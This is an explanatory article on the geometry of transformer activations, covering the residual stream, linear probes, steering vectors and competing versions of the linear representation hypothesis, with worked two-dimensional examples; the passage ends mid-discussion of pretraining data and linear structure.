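# Why interpretability researchers study the geometry of vector spaces: linear probes, directions and the explanation of deep networks

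## What does it mean to treat a network's activations as points in a space?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out what information a trained neural network holds at each stage and how it gets from an input to an output. This is difficult because nobody decided in advance what the numbers inside a network should stand for. When a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every word. Much of the field therefore treats each list as the coordinates of a point, in a space with one dimension per number, and studies distances, directions and angles in that space.

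An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position in the text. A list of two numbers gives a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three gives a point in a room. Language models use lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions, but the formulas for length and angle are the same however long the list is.

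### One token's path through a transformer

The transformer, a network design from 2017, is the standard architecture for large language models. It predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Northeastern's *Week 1*, the opening notes of a university course on interpretability, uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", for which the model predicts "trumpet". The model makes this prediction from the vector at the last position, so the token to trace is "the".

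The model starts by looking up "the" in a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector of $d$ numbers, called the token's embedding. In the original transformer $d$ was 512 (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025), and in large models it can reach the tens of thousands. In the simplest design, the model then adds another vector for the token's position in the text. At this stage the vector contains no information about Miles Davis, because "the" has the same embedding in every sentence. A model that stopped here could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack" (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). That knowledge is nearly useless for predicting what follows "the".

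The vector next passes through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer (also called an MLP layer). Neither layer replaces the vector. Each one computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{feedforward}(x')$$

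The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. Researchers say a layer "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix of learned weights, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output.

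Attention is the only step that moves information from one token's stream to another's. An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel.

- It multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a "query", and multiplies the vectors of the current and all earlier tokens by another matrix to get their "keys".
- It compares the query with each key by a dot product (defined below) and converts the scores into weights that sum to one.
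- It multiplies the same vectors by a third matrix to get "values", adds the values up in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the current token's stream through a fourth matrix.

A head that gave most of its weight to "Davis" would in this way carry information about the musician into the stream at "the".

The feedforward layer works on each position separately. It compares the vector with learned patterns, often four times as many as the stream has dimensions. In *Formulation*, a set of seminar notes, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe these patterns, which are the columns of the layer's input matrix, as pattern detectors. Each comparison yields one number. An activation function is then applied to each number separately; a common one, the ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each resulting number multiplies its pattern's output vector,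 and the layer adds the sum of these scaled vectors to the stream. The intermediate numbers are the activities of the layer's neurons.

The unembedding follows the last block. It is a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, and the dot product of the final vector with a token's column is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the output as $\text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_L)W_U)$, where $h_L$ is the last residual-stream vector, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is layer normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale. "Trumpet" gets the highest probability if the final vector has a larger dot product with its column than with any other. A language model's last step is therefore a geometric comparison by construction, whatever happens in the earlier layers.

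### Reading and adding, in two dimensions

The dot product of two vectors is what you get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The other terms follow from it. The length of a vector is $\|x\| = \sqrt{x \cdot x}$, which is Pythagoras's theorem. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by both lengths,

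$$\cos\theta = \frac{w \cdot x}{\|w\|\,\|x\|}$$

and it runs from 1, when they point the same way, to −1, when they point opposite ways. Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. The cosine ignores length and the dot product does not, which is an easy thing to lose track of when comparing results that use one or the other.

A direction, as interpretability researchers use the word, is a line through activation space along which they take some quantity to vary. They write it as a vector, whose length may or may not matter. Suppose a network had only two numbers per token, and suppose the direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ tracked how strongly the text is about music. (Both suppositions are for the sake of arithmetic.) At some token the activation vector is $x = (2, 1)$. The reading along $w$ is

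$$w \cdot x = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$$

Since $w$ has length 1, this number is how far $x$ extends along $w$. The cosine of the angle between $x$ and $w$ is about 0.89, so the angle is about 27 degrees.

Now add three steps of $w$ to the activation. The new vector is $x + 3w = (2 + 1.8,\ 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4)$, and the new reading is $0.6 \times 3.8 + 0.8 \times 3.4 = 5.0$. It went up by exactly three. In general

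$$w \cdot (x + cw) = w \cdot x + c\,\|w\|^2$$

so with a direction of length 1, adding $c$ copies raises the reading by $c$. Other readings of the same vector may or may not move:

| Direction | Reading at $x = (2, 1)$ | Reading at $x + 3w = (3.8, 3.4)$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$, orthogonal to $w$ | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| first axis, $(1, 0)$ | 2.0 | 3.8 |
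| second axis, $(0, 1)$ | 1.0 | 3.4 |

Adding $w$ doesn't change the reading along $v$, because $v$ is at right angles to $w$, but it changes the readings along both axes, because neither axis is at right angles to $w$. If a later layer used the first axis for something unrelated to music, adding $w$ would disturb that too.

Researchers can read a representation and change it with the same kind of object, a vector $w$. Northeastern's *Week 2* teaches the two operations together for this reason. Researchers get a linear probe by fitting $w$ to labelled examples so that the reading predicts some property. They use $w$ as a steering vector when they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs.

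A subspace is the flat region made up of all the points reachable by adding multiples of one or more directions, which are said to span it. One direction spans a line, and two span a plane. Each attention head in the original transformer used 64-dimensional subspaces of the 512-dimensional stream, so different heads could in principle write to separate subspaces without altering each other's information. A basis is a set of directions whose multiples can be added to reach every point in exactly one way. A point stays the same when the basis changes, but its coordinates depend on the basis. The activation above is $(2, 1)$ in the basis formed by the two axes and $(2, -1)$ in the basis formed by $w$ and $v$, because $x = 2w - v$.

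### Neurons as axes

Each neuron is one axis of the space. Neuron $i$ corresponds to the vector $e_i$ that has a 1 in the $i$th place and 0 everywhere else, and its activity is the dot product $e_i \cdot h$ with the activation vector $h$. The neurons' directions are therefore orthogonal to one another, but most directions in the space don't correspond to any single neuron.

*Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) contrasts local representation, the hypothesis that each neuron stands for one thing, with distributed representation, in which every neuron takes part in encoding many concepts. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart advocated the distributed view in the 1980s. The direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ is a small example of it, because the music reading depends on both neurons. The activations $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1.5)$ have music readings of 2.0 and zero, but someone who watched only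 the first neuron could not tell them apart. Bau reasons that if information is distributed like this, researchers should examine the vector space of all the neurons together. Researchers still disagree about whether to give up on single neurons altogether.

How much attention the axes deserve also depends on the place in the network. In the middle of a feedforward layer the activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so the axes differ from other directions in a way that matters to the computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis and typically reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis gives features some reason to line up with the axes, but no guarantee that they will. (A feature is a property that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a name for it; a concept is a property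 people can name.)

The residual stream has no such axes. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same outputs from different numbers. In the two-dimensional example, a quarter turn sends $x = (2, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$ and $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ to $(-0.8, 0.6)$. Every coordinate changes, but the reading is still $0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0$.

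Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied this rotation to a trained model whose normalisation step they had altered to treat all axes alike, and its prediction error barely changed. But they wanted to explain why a few coordinates of the stream in trained transformers take values up to twenty times larger than any other, even though nothing in the architecture requires this. They tentatively attribute it to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because Adam rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. The claim that the stream has no special axes therefore applies to the architecture, and some axes can still stand out in a trained model.

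This leaves a practical problem. In a feedforward layer researchers can at least go through the neurons one after another, whereas in the residual stream they have to find the directions first. They can start from a concept they already have in mind. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman", for instance, gives a candidate for a gender direction. Or they can search without naming concepts beforehand, and for this the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

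$$h \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n, \quad \text{with most of the } a_i \text{ equal to zero}$$

Training determines both the dictionary directions $d_i$ and the rule that sets the amounts $a_i$, and people then try to work out what each direction stands for. The dictionary normally has many more directions than the space has dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

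### What researchers want from the geometry

The simplest tool for reading what a model represents at a given moment is the logit lens, which needs no new training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. In an example from Northeastern, the top-scoring word after "Miles Davis plays the" changes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet" in successively later layers. The method assumes that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that its output is uninterpretable in earlier layers. A linear probe avoids that assumption by learning its own direction at each layer, but it needs labelled examples.

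Researchers also want to change what a model represents, and thereby what it does. To do this, they add a vector to the model's activations while it is producing text, as with $3w$ above but in a few thousand dimensions. *Neural Geometry* (2026), a series of posts from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents geometry as a way to understand, improve and control AI models.

The remaining aim, and the most demanding, is to explain how a network computes its output. The additive structure of the residual stream gives a place to start. Because the final vector is a sum, the score of any token $t$ is a sum as well, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes it out in essentially this form:

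$$\text{logit}_t = x_0 \cdot u_t + \sum_{l} a_l \cdot u_t + \sum_{l} m_l \cdot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the token's column in the unembedding matrix, $x_0$ is the starting embedding, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention and feedforward layers at depth $l$ added to the stream. The split is exact if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. The formula gives how much each layer directly pushed the final vector toward "trumpet". But an early layer may matter mostly because a later layer reads what it added, and tracing that indirect effect requires knowing which directions the later layer reads and what they represent.

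Treating activations as points is easiest if a concept corresponds to one direction and its intensity to the distance along that direction, which is roughly what researchers mean by the linear representation hypothesis. An activation vector is still a point in a space if the network instead arranges its concepts around circles or in no simple shape.

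## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims, and some of these can hold where others fail. Most discussions start from the wording in *Toy Models of Superposition*. There Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction in activation space, and if the activation vector is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present, each multiplied by how active the feature is:

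$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots + x_nW_n$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength. The idea comes from word embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector close to the embedding of "queen", as it would if gender and royalty were two directions that add.

The formula alone is a weak claim. In the two-dimensional example, the activation $(2, 1)$ equals $2w - v$, but it can also be written as a combination of any other two directions that aren't parallel. The hypothesis adds that, for some particular set of directions, the amounts $x_i$ track properties that the network represents. It therefore depends heavily on what counts as a feature, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as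 "cat". If features are properties that people understand, the definition leaves out a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might represent before chemists discover it. Elhage and colleagues settle, loosely, on properties for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular.

The hypothesis requires only that the activation vector be a linear function of the features' strengths. The network almost certainly computes those features from the text nonlinearly.

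### Features that add, and features that fit on a line

In July 2024 Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this definition had run two claims together. One is that each feature is one-dimensional, so that a single number along a single direction describes it completely. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, for which Olah gives two criteria:

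- Composition as addition: when two features are present together, the activation is the sum of what each would contribute alone.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature becomes more intense, its contribution gets longer without turning.

A feature can meet both criteria without fitting on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days of the week around a circle in a plane. In a network that does this, the vector for Tuesday could still grow longer as Tuesday matters more to the text, and it could still add to the vectors for other features. But changing Tuesday to Wednesday would rotate the vector instead of lengthening it. Such a network would satisfy Olah's definition but not the 2022 one.

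Olah thinks it matters more that features add and scale than that each has only one dimension. If some features have several dimensions, researchers can keep most of their methods, because each fixed value of such a feature, such as Tuesday, still has its own direction that a probe can find. If features didn't add and scale, researchers would have to reconsider questions as basic as how to think about a network's weights. Olah also considers, but doesn't adopt, a third criterion, which is that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, up to some noise.

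Engels and colleagues divide the hypothesis in a similar way. They dispute that all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and they keep the claim that an activation is a sum of a few active features. Their replacement widens the terms of the sum:

$$h = \sum_i v_i f_i \quad \longrightarrow \quad h = \sum_i V_i \mathbf{f}_i$$

On the left, $f_i$ is a number and $v_i$ is a vector. On the right, $\mathbf{f}_i$ is a short list of numbers and $V_i$ is a matrix whose columns span a small subspace. This change needs a further condition to be meaningful, because any two one-dimensional features can be combined and called a two-dimensional feature. So only irreducible features count, meaning those that no rotation and shift of the coordinates can split into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might split in the first way,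 and a feature for breeds of dog might split in the second.

Addition has a difficulty of its own, which is that a sum doesn't depend on order. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, take a network that reverses sequences of numbers. It has to store 2, 1, 7 differently from 2, 7, 1, but if each number contributes one vector, the two sums are identical. One can restore the difference by treating "a 2 in first place" as a feature, at the price of a separate feature for every number in every place. Zhang and McCoy instead build each contribution from a vector $f_i$ for the item and a vector $r_i$ for its place:

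$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Researchers fitted a version of this formula to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, then gave the networks' decoders the fitted vectors in place of the real ones. The decoders produced the right output 99.97% of the time. The fit was looser in three large language models reading simple sentences, where it accounted for over 60% of the variation in the activations. The formula is still a sum, so it meets Olah's first criterion if item-place pairs count as features. It adds a rule that relates the direction for "a 2 in first place" to the one for "a 2 in second place".

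### All features, or some

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, and a weak version, in which they represent some of them that way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) adopts this distinction from Lewis Smith, who argued in 2024 that the strong version could be wrong.

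One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and the survey lists several besides the days of the week. For example, Csordás and colleagues found that the GRU, an older kind of network, stores a token's position in concentric layers.

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply to a counterexample that the researchers picked the wrong features, and sometimes they are right. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The first result alone would have looked like a counterexample. But if defenders can always give this reply, no evidence can count against the hypothesis. The irreducibility condition helps because it specifies in advance when a circle doesn't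 count as two ordinary features.

The weak version is much harder to test, because it claims only that some features have directions, so finding a feature without one doesn't refute it. Evidence from one case is also a poor guide to the next. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) use "gender" to mean the change from "king" to "queen", whereas Templeton and colleagues use it to mean gender bias in sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question. A direction for one is not evidence of a direction for the other. Similarly, a result about LLaMA 2 need not hold for its successors.

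The weak version, read literally, is already established, since researchers have found many features with directions. They don't know which features have directions, at which layers, or what share of all features these make up.

### Differences, readings and steering

Even for one feature in one model, "has a direction" can mean different things. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, recalls giving up on whether the hypothesis was true in order to work out what it meant. Researchers had been studying three things with no obvious connection, and Park and colleagues give each a formal definition:

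- Subspace: pairs of words that differ in only one concept differ by vectors that point the same way, as in $e(\text{queen}) - e(\text{king}) \approx e(\text{woman}) - e(\text{man})$, where $e$ stands for a word's vector.
- Measurement: a linear probe, $w \cdot h + b$, predicts the concept from the activation.
- Intervention: adding a steering vector, $h + \alpha v$, changes that concept in the output and leaves unrelated ones alone.

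At the last layer there is a connection. The softmax there turns differences between the tokens' scores, $h \cdot u_t$, into ratios of probability. For a text that could continue with either word,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot u_{\text{queen}} - h \cdot u_{\text{king}} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

If the difference $u_{\text{woman}} - u_{\text{man}}$ and the differences for other male-female word pairs point the same way, then one direction measures, for every pair, how much more probability the model gives the female word, so the subspace property of the unembedding yields a probe. Park and colleagues prove a matching result for steering vectors, and show that the probe and steering directions coincide under a suitably chosen way of measuring angles, which they call the causal inner product.

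The proof depends on the softmax, so it covers only the last layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. Probing and steering for sentiment, for example, both work best in the middle layers and less well after that. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

Away from the last layer, nothing guarantees that the vector which reads a concept is also the vector which changes it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that the two behave differently under a change of coordinates. Suppose an engineer doubled the first coordinate of every activation and halved all the weights that later read it. Leaving normalisation aside, the network's outputs would be the same as before. The activation $(2, 1)$ becomes $(4, 1)$, and a steering vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ has to become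 $(1.2, 0.8)$ to have the same effect. But a probe that used $(0.6, 0.8)$ has to become $(0.3, 0.8)$ to give the same reading, since

$$0.3 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0 = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1$$

Two vectors that were identical are now about 36 degrees apart, but the network still computes the same function. Researchers who compare a probe with a steering vector by cosine similarity, or who steer with a probe's weights, assume that one set of coordinates is the right one. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state this assumption, though they don't object to it.

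### Stored linearly, readable linearly

A feature can also be one of the terms in the sum and still be out of reach of a linear probe. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two conditions:

$$h = Az \qquad \text{and} \qquad |b_i \cdot h - z_i| < \varepsilon$$

The first is linear storage, in which $z$ lists the strengths of all the features and the columns of $A$ are their directions. The second is linear readability, which means that each feature $i$ has a probe vector $b_i$ that recovers its strength to within a small error $\varepsilon$.

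A model can store features linearly even if a linear probe can't read each one without interference. Suppose a plane holds three features, one along the first axis, one along the second, and a third, for music, along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activation is a weighted sum of these three directions, so the storage is linear. A linear probe for the first feature should return 1 at $(1, 0)$ and 0 at $(0, 1)$, and the only vector that does this is $b = (1, 0)$. But on a text that is purely about music, the activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the probe returns 0.6 when it should return 0. A nonlinear decoder could still get all three features right if only one were ever active at a time, because each feature's activations would then lie on a separate line.

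Elhage and colleagues treated linearly stored features as linearly readable too, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. In superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions, that holds only if the other features interfere little. The probe vector must have a small dot product with every other feature's storage direction, but it doesn't have to equal the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues prove that requiring linear readability as well as linear storage raises the number of dimensions a network needs.

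A linear classifier can also separate a concept's values when there is no consistent direction between them, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes these two properties. For example, if two singular nouns sit at $(-1, 0)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and their plurals at $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -4)$, the sign of the first coordinate separates singular from plural perfectly. But the differences are $(2, 3)$ and $(2, -6)$, and adding $(2, 3)$ to the second noun gives $(1, 5)$, far from its plural.

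### Fixing the model, layer, feature and data

These ambiguities have spread as more papers use the phrase. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar and counted 11 new papers with the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also sorted the papers they discuss by how each treats the hypothesis. The largest group, nearly forty papers, takes it as a reason to use linear methods such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Eleven papers offer supporting examples and six offer counterexamples. These papers are a selection from the literature, so the proportions are only rough.

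If the hypothesis fails for a given model and layer, a paper that relied on it loses its reason for preferring linear methods, though its observations still stand. Researchers who try only linear methods can also miss a nonlinear one that works better. In 2021, White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones.

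Lee and colleagues propose assessing the hypothesis one feature at a time. A claim should name the model, layer, feature and dataset, because the answer can change with any of them. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. Merullo and colleagues found a linear map from countries to their capitals inside two language models, but none from companies to their chief executives.

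The claim should also specify whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use. Formation means that, for some matrix $W$ and offset $b$, the average error on the chosen data $D$ stays within a tolerance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(W h_l(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for input $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value, and $\ell$ is the penalty for predicting it wrongly. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires 95% accuracy. The model uses the feature if a specified intervention on the representation changes the model's output as a real change in the feature would.

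A probe can show that a network represents a feature, but not that the network uses that representation. Adding a positive multiple of $w$ to an activation always raises the reading along $w$, whatever the later layers do with it, so a researcher who wants to show use has to check how the network's output changes.

Unlike the weak version, this one can be false, but it claims less than Olah's because formation means only that one feature is linearly readable. The singular and plural nouns above would pass the test even though changing singular to plural adds a different vector each time. Researchers still choose $\varepsilon$ and the intervention, so two groups that chose differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same activations.

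| Version | Claim | What would refute it | Method that tests it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Every feature the network uses has its own direction | One feature without one, such as an irreducible circle | A search for features that no single direction captures |
| Weak | Some features have their own direction | Nothing, in practice | Any method can confirm it with one success |
| Mathematical linearity | Features add, and intensity changes only length | A combination that differs from the sum of its parts, or a scaling that changes more than intensity | Comparing activations for features alone, together and at different intensities |
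| Subspace | Pairs that differ in one concept differ by parallel vectors | Differences that point in unrelated directions | Comparing difference vectors across new pairs |
| Linear storage | The activation is a sum of a few feature directions, $h = Az$ | Activations that no such sum reproduces | Sparse autoencoders, with a check on how well they reconstruct activations |
| Measurement, or formation | A linear function of the activation predicts the feature | Error above the tolerance for the named model, layer, feature and data | A linear probe, tested on new examples |
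| Intervention, or use | Changing the activation changes the output as a change in the feature would | An output that stays the same, or changes in unrelated ways | Steering and other interventions |

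## Why would training make a network store concepts as directions?

Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn each word's vector only from how often words appear near one another. Nobody designed the vectors to have a direction for gender, yet they support analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". To complete such an analogy, Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and chose the word whose vector made the smallest angle with the result. If "man" were at $(1, 1)$, "woman" at $(1, 3)$ and "king" at $(5, 1)$, the result would be $(5, 3)$, and the answer would be "queen" if its vector were closer in angle to $(5, 3)$ than any other candidate's.

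Researchers have since looked for the cause in the network's architecture, the training objective, the training data and the way training proceeds. The pattern they are trying to explain is less regular than the example of "king" and "queen" suggests.

### How regular the analogies are

The Google test, the standard test from 2013, has 19,544 questions, and over half of its questions about meaning concern countries and their capitals. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a more balanced set called BATS, with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. GloVe vectors trained for the paper solved 80.4% of the Google test but only 28.5% of BATS. (The 75% that Lee and colleagues quote for the Google test belongs to an older set of GloVe vectors.) A second model, built directly from co-occurrence counts, solved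 77% of the BATS questions on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but only 25% on male-female pairs such as "actor" and "actress" and 3% on parts and wholes. A relation that fails this test isn't a constant offset, though another method may still recover it from the vectors.

The analogy test can give the correct answer even when the two offsets point in very different directions, because it excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Suppose "man" is at $(1, 1)$, "woman" at $(1.1, 1.2)$ and "king" at $(5, 1)$. Adding the offset from "man" to "woman" to "king" gives $(5.1, 1.2)$, which is very close to "king" itself. But "king" is excluded, so if "queen" is at $(5.3, 0.5)$ and no other word is nearer, the answer is "queen", even though the offset from "king" to "queen" is more than 120 degrees away from the one that was added. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces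 using word analogies* (2016) raises this problem for plurals, which tend to lie close to their singulars anyway. Reversing the direction of an analogy also changed accuracy substantially, although the offset was the same.

In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) replaced the standard analogy test with two measurements. The first tests whether offsets between two broad classes of words are similar even for mismatched pairs, such as France–London and China–Ottawa. The second tests whether correctly matched pairs, such as France–Paris and China–Beijing, have a regular relation of their own. They concluded that the standard test is flawed but that several popular embeddings do encode linguistic regularities. A good explanation should therefore account for both the relations that are stored as directions and those that aren't.

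### Architecture

Layers read the residual stream through dot products, so one neuron can detect a feature stored along a direction in a single step. Other arrangements need more computation. In a plane, for example, the boundary at which a neuron switches on is a straight line, so if a feature were present only inside a triangle, the network would need three neurons, one for each side, and a further step to combine them.

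Directions also work well because layers write by adding to a shared vector. If two layers detect that a text is about music, each can add a multiple of the music direction, and a later layer reads the total.

This makes directions convenient but not inevitable. The GRU also reads its state through matrices, yet it stored token positions in concentric layers. Word2vec and GloVe have no later layers to read their vectors, yet they still produced analogies. The argument also doesn't explain why capitals do better than parts and wholes, since the same matrices read both. Henighan and Olah suggested in 2023 that networks may favour information they can retrieve easily, a suggestion that Lee and colleagues describe as largely speculative.

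### The training objective

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that linear structure comes from learning to predict the next token, whatever the architecture. They model language as a set of $m$ yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". Each possible next token corresponds to one combination of answers, and each context determines some of those answers. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is female. The probability of each token depends only on the answers that the context determines.

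The network in this model has a vector $f(d)$ for each kind of context $d$ and an unembedding vector $g(c)$ for each token $c$. It turns their dot products into probabilities with a softmax. It has no layers, so training can adjust each vector freely.

The first case is contexts that leave gender open. As in the proof by Park and colleagues, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is the dot product of $f(d)$ with $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$. If a female word is half as likely as its male counterpart in all these contexts, for royals and commoners alike, then in a network that has learned this, $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$ and $g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})$ both have a dot product of $\log \tfrac{1}{2}$ with every such $f(d)$. The two differences are therefore the same vector, except possibly in directions at right angles to all of these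 $f(d)$.

The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent. If a larger share of rulers than of commoners are men, the ratios differ and the proof no longer applies. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues can show only that the differences lie in a subspace with few dimensions. They consider the assumption too strict for real language, so they add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the prediction error.

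This argument uses the contexts that do settle gender. After a context that calls for a female word, the correct probability of "king" in the model is zero. A softmax can't output zero, so the error keeps falling as $g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})$ gets longer, and gradient descent keeps lengthening it. Each step adds a combination of the same context vectors to this difference and to $g(\text{woman}) - g(\text{man})$. An earlier theorem about this kind of error function implies that the direction of growth eventually depends only on the contexts, not on the initial difference.

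For example, suppose the two differences start at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are at right angles. If training adds $(6, 8)$ to both, they become $(7, 8)$ and $(6, 9)$, and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.99. Researchers call a tendency like this an implicit bias because the error function doesn't directly reward parallel differences.

The theorem covers a small part of the real problem. It assumes that there are only two kinds of context, that their vectors stay fixed and that training runs forever. A companion theorem lets training change the context vectors too, provided that all the vectors start at right angles to one another and with equal lengths. The differences between context vectors then also line up with the differences between unembedding vectors.

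In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found linear structure under weaker assumptions. They drew the dependencies between concepts at random and trained on all the conditional probabilities. The unembedding differences for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, they compared the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages with 27 concept differences in the unembedding. The matching concepts aligned best, but with lower cosines than in the simulations. The experiments show that the training objective is enough to produce linear structure when all concepts are yes-or-no, but the evidence that it is the cause in a real language model is weaker.

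### The training data

Data can help to explain why some relations become linear and others don't. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, start from a table of how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

$$M(i, j) = \frac{P(i, j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Levy and Goldberg had shown in 2014 that word2vec approximately factorises the logarithm of this table, meaning that it looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce the entries. Korchinski and colleagues describe each word by $d$ attributes with values $+1$ or $-1$, and assume that each attribute independently multiplies the chance that two words appear together. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. If $a$ and $b$ are the two words' values for attribute $k$, the term has the form

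$$\delta_k + \eta_k(a + b) + \gamma_k ab$$

where the Greek letters are constants. It follows that the best vectors are linear functions of the attributes, plus a constant. Switching one attribute from $-1$ to $+1$ adds the same vector to every word, so the analogies are exact. If one factorises $M$ itself, products of several attributes remain and can spoil the analogies, which fits the better results researchers get with the logarithm.

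The model depends on the assumption that being female changes which words appear nearby in the same way for "queen" as for "actress". Words with several meanings, such as "bank", violate this assumption. The model also concerns attributes with separate values, whereas a continuous quantity can produce a curve instead of a direction. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) analyses that case.

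Chiang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the analogies still work when researchers remove every direct pairing of a male word with its female counterpart. The gender direction can therefore arise without texts that mention kings and queens together. The model accounts for this. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the table, and removing all the pairs for one attribute blanks only 256 entries. The rest still reflect the fact that male and female words tend to appear near different words. Korchinski and colleagues blanked the corresponding entries in counts from Wikipedia and found only a small loss of accuracy.

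For facts in language models, though, direct co-occurrence does predict linear structure. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a musician and an instrument. They took the vector $s$ for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and the final vector $o$ from which the model predicts "trumpet", and asked whether one matrix and offset served the whole relation:

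$$o \approx Ws + b$$

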